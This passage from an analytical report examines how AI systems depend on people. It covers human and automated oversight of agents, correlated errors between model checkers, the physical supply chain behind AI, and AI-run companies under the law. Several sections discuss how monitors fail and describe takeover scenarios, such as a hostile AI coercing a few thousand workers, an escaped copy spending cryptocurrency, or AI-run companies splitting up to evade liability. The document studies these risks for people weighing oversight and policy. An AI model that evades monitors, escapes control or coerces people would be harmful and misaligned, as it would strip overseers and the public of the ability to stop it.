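Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, so its user takes shortcuts, such as assuming it will follow its plan. People who use agents also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train models on what people approve, and tired people approve confident, simple summaries, so models may learn to write them. This would make careful checking harder for the next person.

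Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that tired supervisors miss more, but suggests that fatigue is not the main problem. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The breaks and rotations that Mitchell and colleagues recommend might raise a tired supervisor's catch rate from 5% back to 17%, which would still be very poor.

The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weaker. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results, and Anthropic's experienced users interrupt more often. Mitchell and colleagues cite early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, but this does not show that those people supervise badly. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the feedback loop they suggest, though it is plausible because people tend to prefer models that flatter them.

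They also argue that people will not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for someone to judge, they say, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen, and agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people can still exercise judgement if they get fewer and better questions. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that agents finish a unit of work and then present all of it for review.

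Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that people are poor at approving actions one by one, but they want developers and employers to support the supervisor, whereas Anthropic handed most of the checking to software. A firm that follows the cost rule for human checks will usually choose Anthropic's solution because it is cheaper and, at least in this test, caught far more.

### When one model checks another

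How much a second checker helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors, and two checkers each miss 100 of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second checker misses a tenth of what the first one missed, so 10 errors get past both. If the checkers are copies that miss the same errors, all 100 get through.

Real checkers usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose both always catch 800 easy errors, and each has an even chance of catching any of the other 200. Each still misses about 100, but about 50 errors now get past both.

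| How the mistakes are related | Missed by each checker | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 |
| Both struggle with the same 200 errors | 100 | 50 |
| Identical | 100 | 100 |

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same mathematics to one model that writes software and another that checks it. The chance that a flaw gets into the software and past the checker is

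P = b × t + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the average chance that the first model introduces a flaw, t is the average chance that the checker misses it, and the covariance measures how much both chances rise on the same cases. For the two checkers who struggle with the same 200 errors, the same calculation gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.04, or 5%. Two models trained on mostly the same public code are likely to have a positive covariance, because if the first model writes a mistake that resembles normal code, the checker will probably miss it for the same reason.

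In a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs that people had written independently also failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Researchers repeated the experiment in 2026 with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found many shared failures, mainly where the instructions were difficult or ambiguous. Ghanem also cites evidence that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Nobody has yet tested Ghanem's central claim, that models that write, defend and attack the same software all fail together.

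Anthropic's results allow a similar calculation for a person and a machine. The automated check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those (5%), compared with nearly 15% of the commands that the check blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. They presumably did worse because the commands that the check missed were harder to recognise as dangerous. Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

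### Reducing shared mistakes

Ghanem's simplest remedy is to use models that differ. In the 2026 experiment with coding agents, taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they fail differently, because the companies train on overlapping data. Ghanem therefore wants organisations to measure shared failures by planting known flaws, and to repeat the test whenever either model changes. A checker that misses 10% of planted flaws but 40% of those the other model wrote is four times as likely to miss the mistakes it is meant to catch.

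Tools that follow fixed rules don't share a model's tendencies. The building-materials wholesaler could have a simple program reject any invoice without a matching delivery note, however fluently the agent explained the omission. But the rule would not detect that the wholesaler was ordering twice as much cement as it could sell. Mathematical proofs have the same limit, since they can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification is right.

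Ghanem recommends that human checkers record their judgement before seeing the machine's answer, practise without AI, and work through cases with planted errors. Airports already do a version of the last of these by inserting false images of weapons into the pictures that baggage screeners see.

Even if machines did most of the checking, Ghanem would still have people decide what a system is supposed to do, answer for the results, and be able to stop it. None of this requires anyone to approve individual actions. A responsible person would decide in advance which actions the system may take, and the system could act alone within those limits if it could quickly undo mistakes. It could run with nobody watching only if mistakes also did little harm, an independent check existed, and attackers had little chance to manipulate it. The system would then have independence in tasks but little in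 decisions, because people could still reverse what it did.

People who are out of practice may still have to handle the difficult cases. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge an unusually risky session after perhaps weeks of approving nothing, which is very close to the situation Bainbridge described. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

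### Trained operators in real control rooms

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) reviewed 53 experiments on people working with AI. Most paired one person with one AI, often in a game, an object-sorting task, or an aviation, military or space task. Power grid operators, by contrast, work in teams and have alarms, years of training and colleagues they can call. The staff who restored the Spanish and Portuguese grid overnight in 2025 did so with little real experience of such a blackout.

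Laboratory studies could be too pessimistic about people like these, but they could also be too optimistic. Researchers make the automation fail several times in an afternoon, while an operator may go years without a failure. A student who saw a failure ten minutes ago has a much better reason to keep looking than an operator who has never seen one. Researchers make failures frequent because they need enough of them to study. If a control room had a serious automation failure every five years on average, they would have to follow 100 control rooms for a year to observe about 20.

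Complacency and automation bias don't seem to go away with experience. Ghanem cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that found both in experts as well as novices, and found that both resisted training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* did find that warnings make people less likely to pick up an AI's biases, but a warning that works for an hour in an experiment may not work for a whole career.

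Simulators are the usual compromise. They are good for practising a response but less useful for measuring attention, because operators in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. Planting false faults during normal work would measure attention better. This is much riskier in a power station than at an airport, because an operator who believes a false reading might shut down a reactor, whereas a baggage screener who believes a false image only opens a suitcase.

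## The physical work that keeps AI running

Even an unsupervised AI system would stop soon after its data centre lost electricity or cooling. Self-sufficient AI, in Cotra's sense, would have to do all the physical work that prevents this. People do much of that work today, with the help of many machines.

### From the power station to the mine

The table below divides the supply chain that Planned Obsolescence describes into six links. The last column gives rough estimates of what would happen if the people at one link stopped working and everyone else continued.

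| Link | What machines do | What people do | If the people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations and grid | Balance supply and demand, cut off faulty lines | Refuel, repair, restart after a blackout | Blackouts within days |
| Data centres | Adjust the cooling, move work off failed computers | Build the site, replace chips and pumps | A decline over months or years |
| Chip factories | Carry wafers, carry out each production step | Install and maintain machines, trace defects | No new chips within days, but old ones last for years |
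| Quartz and metals | Drive trucks and trains at some large mines | Blast rock, repair machinery, run refineries | Stocks run down over months |
| Transport | Drive a few lorry routes, move containers in some ports | Crew ships, drive most lorries, fasten cargo | Spare parts stop arriving |
| Robots | Weld, paint and lift | Assemble, set up and repair the robots | Robots break down over months |

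The International Energy Agency counted about 76 million energy jobs worldwide in 2024. When an American nuclear power station stops to refuel, every 18 to 24 months, about a thousand temporary workers join the permanent staff for several weeks. Drones can inspect power lines, but crews still climb the pylons to replace broken parts.

Building a data centre takes far more people than running one. More than 6,000 people were working on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in September 2025. Once a site is open, software handles most failures, though it can't replace broken parts. While Meta was training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, but staff had to do significant manual work only three times. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of the stops. If each of those had ruined a chip, the site would have lost about 9% of its chips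 a year, and half would still have worked after seven years, though pumps and power equipment would probably have failed before then.

In a modern chip factory, vehicles on overhead tracks carry wafers from machine to machine, and workers rarely touch them. But people install, adjust and repair the machines. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, employs more than 80,000 people. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto wafers. Its newest model arrives in about 250 crates, and about 250 engineers take six months to install it.

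Chipmakers' suppliers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, most of which comes from two companies' mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped mining at both companies in September 2024, and they could not fully resume until they had roads and power again. Rio Tinto has partly automated its mines in Western Australia. Supervisors in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, oversee its driverless trucks and trains, but mechanics still work at the mines.

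Damon Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would hardly slow an automated economy. This is a good argument about cost, but losing the supply of even a cheap input can stop everything that depends on it. People in the chip industry feared this would happen when flooding hit Spruce Pine, a major source of the high-purity quartz used in chipmaking.

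Factories around the world installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, which put the total in use at nearly 4.7 million. Most are arms bolted to the floor that repeat one programmed job. People have to bring them parts, clear jams and repair them, and makers of humanoid robots hope their machines will take over that work.

### Humanoid robots in late 2026

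Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as in the first half of 2025. More than 16,000 followed in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

Other counts differ widely. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* gives another firm's figure of 19,100 for the first half, while ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance that put Chinese makers' shipments alone at over 30,000. The counts may include different machines, since some robots sold as humanoids have wheels instead of legs.

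Few of these robots do the kind of work that keeps AI running. In Counterpoint Research's half-year count, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and about 19% greeted and served customers. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, or about 4,000 robots combined.

Humanoid robots in factories do narrow jobs, some of them well. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from the company Aitu that separate pieces of fabric for sewing. They succeed 97% of the time when working with one product and one type of fabric. If a robot handled a piece every 20 seconds, it would fail about five times an hour, so someone would have to stay nearby. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, said that humanoid robots can perform individual processes well but can't yet run a whole production flow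 without people.

Another robot, the G2, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics factory without an error, according to its maker. One shift is a short test, because a robot that averaged three errors a shift would still have a 5% chance of completing one without any. On a different production line, a G2 tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds each, compared with about 18 for a human worker.

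Videos of robots are much weaker evidence than factory trials. Steve Newman points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) that a company may be showing the one attempt in a hundred that worked.

Battery life is a nuisance but probably not a serious obstacle. Blake (2026), in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026*, reports that the robots run for two to four hours, while factory shifts last eight to twelve. But a robot that ran for three hours and charged for one could work 18 hours a day. Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, has already made its robots work longer between charges and charge faster, according to Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*. Black considers the robots' high price a bigger hurdle.

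Robot prices vary greatly. TechRepublic reports forecasts of nearly 60,000 robots and $1.6 billion in revenue for 2026, which imply an average price of about $27,000. Unitree's child-sized G1 costs about $13,500, while Blake estimates that an industrial model costs $30,000 to $150,000 to make.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. Aitu expects its robot to take about 18 months, 13 times as long. Part of the difference is that Chinese garment workers earn much less than $30 an hour. Binder also assumes that the robot never stops and works as fast as a person, and robots now in factories rarely do both.

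### Whether robots lack good minds or good bodies

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet but disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make robots already in use much more capable, and factories would be ready to produce more of them. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough, because the robots handle objects clumsily, use too much energy, and cost too much to repair.

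If a skilled operator can do a job by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that job, and the robot lacks only the AI to control it. Binder relies on this argument. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remotely controlled machines to perform surgery and build undersea structures.

But those machines were expensive tools for particular jobs, and ordinary humanoids do worse on the same test. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, by Rodney Brooks, quotes the engineer Benjie Holson, who notes that people steering such robots feel no force at the wrist, have no sense of touch through the robot, and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. He guesses from videos that the robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is good enough to fold a towel but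 not to plug in a cable, even when a person is controlling the robot.

Robots' intelligence is also limited. The news summary *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026) reports that today's most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. Executives quoted in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) also say that robots struggle when a task departs from routine. There are early signs of improvement. For example, a model from the company Physical Intelligence nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task nobody had trained it to do.

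So Cotra is probably right about jobs that need strength and common sense, such as carrying spare parts through a cluttered building, while Lee is probably right about jobs that need delicate finger work, which is common in machine repair.

### Hands and touch

Brooks, a longtime roboticist whose companies created the Roomba vacuum, makes the most detailed case that robots' hands are the problem. He describes an experiment by Roland Johansson at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. When Johansson numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could see the match and still had feeling in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of one important class, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

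Brooks then argues that robots are learning from the wrong data. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had good ways to record each and convert it into a useful form. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands using techniques from telephone engineering. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. When Brooks wrote, Tesla and Figure were training their robots mainly on videos of people at work, which record the movements but not the forces involved.

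One reply to Brooks is that the woman with numb fingers did light the match, and a robot that needs 28 seconds instead of seven could still be useful if it works all night. But she had learned the task with full feeling, and Brooks doubts that robots trained only on video will learn such tasks at all. Clara Collier, who chaired the conversation between Cotra and Lee, mentioned that robots might combine pressure sensors with infrared, much as driverless cars add lasers to their cameras. Brooks does not rule this out. He argues against learning from ordinary video alone, so his argument would be much weaker if companies gave their robots good touch sensors.

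Binder replies that crude hands are enough for a clever mind, since amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook. But someone wearing a hook can feel the pull of its cable, and also has another hand or at least feeling in the rest of the body to help.

Engineers could also redesign equipment so that robots need less dexterity. Lee suggested that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. Binder would attach tools directly to a robot's arm so that it doesn't have to grip them. Poor hands would therefore be less of an obstacle in a new factory than in an old power station, where people would first have to replace the existing knobs.

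Brooks also warns that large walking robots are dangerous. They use powerful motors to balance, and when one falls, its legs can hit a bystander very hard. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy. He advises people to stay three metres away. The danger will slow the introduction of robots into workplaces, but it would not hinder a self-sufficient AI, because there would be no people around its robots.

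Brooks expects robots with wheels, grippers and suction cups to eventually do the useful work, and people to still call them humanoids. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this view. But his claim about hands is easy to check. He writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, and that most robot hands are still two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s.

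### Wear and repair

In about 2020, Lee wrote about Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches at George Mason University in Virginia. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still far from common. He suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profits slowed their spread.

A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out. At $30 an hour, the robot could do at most about $5,000 worth of work before each breakdown, so the business would fail if each repair cost more than that.

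A self-sufficient AI could tolerate much less reliable robots than a business could, because it would not have to make a profit. Suppose each robot breaks down after 168 hours of work, and another robot needs eight hours to repair it. Repairs then take up about 5% of the robots' working time. If each repair took 84 hours, they would take up half. The system would become impossible only if each repair took 168 hours or more, because repairs would then use all of the robots' working time. Making spare parts would add to the AI's work.

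Manufacturers are trying to make parts last longer. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a summary of reporting in The Economist, mentions that Reflex Robotics wants its joints to survive 20 million bends. A joint that bent every three seconds, day and night, would reach that number in just under two years.

### How long it would take to build 100 million robots

Cotra asked whether one should simply extrapolate robot production once robot bodies were good enough. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is quite predictable, and thought replacing people might take 100 million robots or even a billion.

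If makers build a robots in the first year and output grows by a factor g every year, then after n years they have built

a × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

Starting from 20,000 robots a year, slightly above the 2025 level, building 100 million would take about 12 years if output doubled every year and about 22 years if it doubled every two years (g of about 1.41). Output in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 64,000 robots a year. Starting from that rate, which is more than three times as high, would only shorten the times to about 11 and 19 years.

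These figures assume that no robot ever wears out. The next table starts from 64,000 a year and counts only robots that still work.

| Working life of a robot | Years to reach 100 million, output doubling yearly | Years, output doubling every two years | Robots needed each year to keep 100 million going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 11 | 19 | 10 million |
| Three years | 11 | 20 | 33 million |
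| One year | 12 | 22 | 100 million |
| One month | 15 | 29 | 1.2 billion |

If robots wear out quickly, building up a large fleet takes only a little longer while output is growing fast, because most of the robots are new. Once growth slows, replacing worn-out robots takes up much of the output. If robots lasted a year, keeping 100 million in service would mean building 100 million a year, more than the number of cars and lorries the world makes each year.

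The growth rate matters most, and it is currently higher than in either case. Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 robot shipments in 2026, three times as many as in 2025. IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 in 2030, so shipments would have to double about every 14 months from 50,000. But sales of a new product often grow fast at first, and the market for robots that dance or collect data is limited. For shipments to keep doubling for a decade, robots will have to become useful to owners of ordinary factories.

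Binder argues that production could grow very fast if AI could do all human mental work. He used American government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on their equipment. Today about four fifths of output goes to consumption, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have no workers. If factories could build robots to do that work, nearly all their output could go into more factories and robots. He calculates that a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction time is included.

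Growth would be slower at first. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time, while robot production climbs from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Binder assumes that AI can operate robots for every necessary job. He makes a strong case that growth would be fast once that was true, but his calculation can't resolve Lee's doubts about whether robots will become that capable.

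### Knowledge that chip workers have not written down

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. An AI that had read every textbook would still lack this tacit knowledge.

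Cotra has two answers. Companies might already have trained AI to do those workers' jobs, because it would be profitable. Or AI might become so good at learning that, even if it did the work badly at first, it could improve by trial and error.

TSMC's first factory in Arizona suggests that tacit knowledge can spread to a new place in a few years, at least when the people who have it can go there and help. In 2023 the company delayed production there from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of workers skilled enough to install its equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. By late 2024, according to press reports, the share of good chips from early production was about the same as in Taiwan.

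Lee's thought experiment is harder because it removes the human workers. But Cotra expects AI and robots to work beside them for years before that could happen. How much the machines would learn depends on their tasks. A robot that only carries boxes would learn little of what the engineer who repairs the lithography machine knows, while one that hands over tools and records each repair might learn a great deal.

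Trial and error would be slow in a chip factory. A wafer typically takes two or three months to process, so an AI that changed an early step might wait that long to see the final result. It could measure the wafer along the way and run many experiments at once, but it couldn't repeat each test in seconds as a coding agent can.

### Which jobs it would pay to automate

Collier suggested that companies would have a much stronger reason to automate chip factories than lunch deliveries. Lee wasn't sure. Replacing the workers would save their wages, but he doubted it would make the factories run dramatically faster, and he assumed they had already automated most routine tasks. Cotra replied that the greater gain would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and trained staff are scarce outside Taiwan.

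Profit is a weaker motive for automation further up the supply chain. A data centre relies on thousands of products, many from small firms that few AI companies have heard of. Suppose one such firm employs 50 people at $50,000 a year each. If developing special robots for the firm cost $100 million, the savings from replacing every worker would take 40 years to cover it. If the firm could instead buy 50 general-purpose robots for $30,000 each, the savings would cover them in about seven months, ignoring upkeep. Cotra therefore expects general-purpose robots to do most of the remaining jobs, much as general AI models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

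Lee expects that companies won't go that far. He argues that for most tasks, a specialised machine is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and can do nearly all the work if a person brings it the parts. Companies would automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire people for the rest, and add more machines and workers as they grow.

The remaining tasks are also spread across many places. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when its machinery jams, and others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. One worker couldn't cover all these places, even if each needed only an hour of human help a day. Neither could one robot, so a self-sufficient AI would need robots at thousands of sites where they had little to do.

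Binder thinks the tasks still left to people would limit growth only slightly. If people still did one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But that economy would employ as many people as before, so production could grow that much without bringing AI any closer to material independence.

Lee calls humanoid robots the "canary in the coal mine" for this question. He would take fast automation with few humanoids as a sign that people will keep an essential role, while a rapid increase in humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he is wrong. Humanoid output is rising rapidly, but Lee means robots that replace a growing share of workers, and a robot that performs in an amusement park doesn't replace a miner. The 18% of output that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 is therefore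 a better indicator than the total. Cotra thinks Lee may be right that humanoids are special, but she would count any kind of machine that takes over more of the supply chain.

### A route without factories

AI might also become self-sufficient without reproducing today's industry, with its lithography, quartz mines and lorry drivers. Cotra suggests that superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratory research to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Planned Obsolescence describes a scenario in which AI eventually runs inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that could replicate within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

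Lee doesn't claim this is impossible. He compares it with flight. Aircraft outdo birds in some respects, but people are nowhere near building one that is as efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. Living tissue may have advantages that steel and plastic can't match, and it could take decades to develop a technology that can.

Bacteria are tiny machines that feed, repair and copy themselves without industry, but they don't show that such machines could run anything like a modern AI model, which needs a vast number of fast, accurate calculations. An AI might use biological machines for mining or repair long before it could run on them, in which case it would still need chips. The argument depends almost entirely on how quickly AI far more intelligent than people could invent new technology. Cotra and Lee also disagree about this, and counting robots doesn't help answer it.

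### How many people AI needs

Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people today's AI needs. She asks, "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?" The rest are the people AI needs. She guesses that there are tens of millions of them, but nobody has measured the number.

Lee also spoke of "tens of millions", but in the context of a future society in which AI made all the important decisions and told people through earpieces what to do with their hands. Cotra thought such an AI would need millions of bodies, but that only thousands might have to be human because robots could supply the rest. Lee rejected this because the jobs left for humans are so scattered, though he wasn't sure whether the true number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

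The answer also depends on how long the AI has to keep running. Power-station crews, grid engineers and data-centre technicians might keep it going for a month. To run for ten years, it would also need people to make chips, transformers and pumps, as well as farmers and doctors to keep all those workers alive.

Shared services make it even harder to count the workers AI depends on. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but they would need more than 1.5% of its power workers to keep running, because workers have to maintain the whole length of a power line even if it supplies only one data centre. If AI companies built their own power stations beside their data centres, the number of people AI needs could fall sharply without any improvement in robots.

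The risk would change greatly if the number of workers an AI needed fell from tens of millions to thousands. Tens of millions of workers in many countries could stop a hostile AI by staying at home, and the AI would have to keep most of society running to feed and supply them. If it needed only a few thousand, it might find willing people or threaten others into helping, and it could house them all in one town. Everyone else could then no longer stop the AI by refusing to work, even though it would still not be self-sufficient.

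## Laws and rules that keep a human in charge

AI systems' legal dependence on people is separate from their physical dependence, and people could end it much faster. Even if robots took over every repair in a data centre, the law could still hold a person responsible for what its AI systems did. A parliament could also free AI systems from legal dependence on people while the systems still needed technicians every day.

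### Why an AI system needs a legal owner

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties of its own. Companies are legal persons, and so is a river in New Zealand, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system is one yet. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes this as a publicity stunt.

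An AI system can't own property, make a contract on its own account or go to court, but it can do business for somebody else. When a building-materials wholesaler's AI agent orders cement, the wholesaler owns the cement and owes the money, even if nobody there saw the order. American law already accepts contracts that software makes, and treats the software as an extension of whoever uses it.

Air Canada denied liability after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and made the airline compensate the customer.

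| What an AI system lacks | Who has it instead | What would end the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of what it earns | Its operator | A law that made AI a legal person, or a company with no human owner |
| Contracts of its own | Its operator | The same |
| Liability for harm | Its operator or developer, or their insurers | The same, plus enough money to pay damages |
| A bank account | A customer whose identity the bank has checked | Banks that accept companies with no person behind them |

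These laws and rules matter most for an AI system that does business openly. An escaped copy with cryptocurrency could spend it without having a legal right to it. The lack of that right would matter mainly if someone cheated the copy, because it couldn't sue.

### A company with no people in it

*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), by the American law professor Shawn Bayern, proposes that software could get around these limits by controlling a company and using the company's rights. His *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) explains the steps. A person sets up a limited liability company, or LLC, a type of American company whose owners are called members. The founder writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides, and then leaves the company. Under the model law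 that more than 20 states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but the operating agreement can remove that deadline. The company can then continue without an owner, under the software's control.

Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said an AI probably couldn't start an LLC there because the state's rules call for "human touches" at various points, according to Government Technology. Bayern's method avoids that problem because a person starts the company.

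Lawyers often tell Bayern that a court would reject such an absurd result. He doubts anyone would have good grounds to ask for that. If a homeowner sells her house to a company that a robot runs, he sees no reason for her to get the house back and keep the money just because the buyer offends her. He also thinks judges would struggle to draw a line, since an LLC whose only member never interferes is hardly different from one with no members. His first argument works for a willing seller but much less well for someone the company has injured, who would have good reason to look for a human to sue.

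LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that a company can be set up without a human controller and considers this dangerous. He expects such companies to do best at crime, because nobody can jail a program or deter it with the threat of capture. A program could also trade through a company without revealing that it is a program. American states generally don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving its registration to another. States compete for registration fees, so each has a reason to ask few questions.

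In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) reports that two researchers have warned that AI-run companies could avoid responsibility by copying themselves. Copying could help because people who win a case against a company can usually take only what that company owns.

Suppose an AI-run company holds $500,000 and has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 million in damage. A safeguard that costs $2,000 a year would halve that chance and save the company an average of $2,500 a year in losses, so the company buys it. Now suppose the business splits into ten companies with $50,000 each. Whichever one does the damage can lose only $50,000, so the safeguard saves the ten companies an average of $250 a year between them, and they drop it. The public still faces the same $1 million loss, now twice as likely. Human owners can split up a business too, but they need people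 to run all the parts, while one program could run ten companies as easily as one.

### Delaware's AI company

Delaware is the legal home of more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, and its government wants to test companies that AI agents manage. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would run without routine human supervision. The company could own property, sue and be sued in its own name, but the agent would not become a legal person.

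*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that AI agents will trade regardless of the law, and that if America offers them no legal status, the business will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. John Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the plan, so he has a commercial interest in it.

The draft keeps each AIC tied to an operator. Every AIC must have a single member, either a person or a Delaware company, who must keep enough cash in it and be able to shut the agent down. One AIC can't be the member of another, which would make it harder for an agent to build a chain of companies. State officials could suspend an AIC, and the trial would end after 30 months. Because it is hard to prove what software intended, courts would presume that the agent intended any consequence an ordinarily prudent person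 would have foreseen.

In return, the member would not normally have to pay the company's debts. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) lists exceptions for fraud, wilful lawbreaking and activities that the member should have known were outside the company's stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the protection is too generous. In October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about the plan and warned that federal legislation might follow. Company taxes and fees bring in about a third of Delaware's revenue, which is the incentive that worries LoPucki.

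Much will depend on how much cash an AIC must hold, which the draft leaves to the secretary of state. In the example above, a company with less than $400,000 would have no financial reason to buy the safeguard. The public might also find it hard to judge how the trial was going, because the draft would exempt many of the companies' records from Delaware's freedom of information law (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). By late November nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature.

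PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that President Javier Milei sent Argentina's Senate a bill for AI-run companies in May. The bill goes further than Delaware's because it would make human shareholders optional. But according to Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous type of company would need a human representative for anything that requires a person's signature, and a human founder with unlimited liability for its initial obligations.

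It would be easier to identify who had signed a contract if the signer were a company rather than an AI system with its own legal personhood. A model may run as thousands of copies that each last a few minutes, and a court would struggle to tell which copy had signed. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a company that people own and AI systems run, partly because a company remains the same legal person even if every part of it changes.

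### Bans on legal personhood

The American states of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, and legislators have introduced similar bills in 12 states since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Tennessee's bill passed by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House (AI Law Wiki, *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). The Missouri House of Representatives' bill *HB 1769* would declare all AI systems non-sentient and ban marriage to them.

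Some sponsors give religious reasons, but the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill gives a practical one, which is to stop companies shifting "accidents onto the AI", as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports. Chesterman likewise worries that if a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should compensate the people it injured, even though the car owns nothing.

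These bans change little for now, because AI systems already had no legal rights. They mainly stop judges from recognising such rights later. They don't cover companies run by software, so they don't affect Bayern's method.

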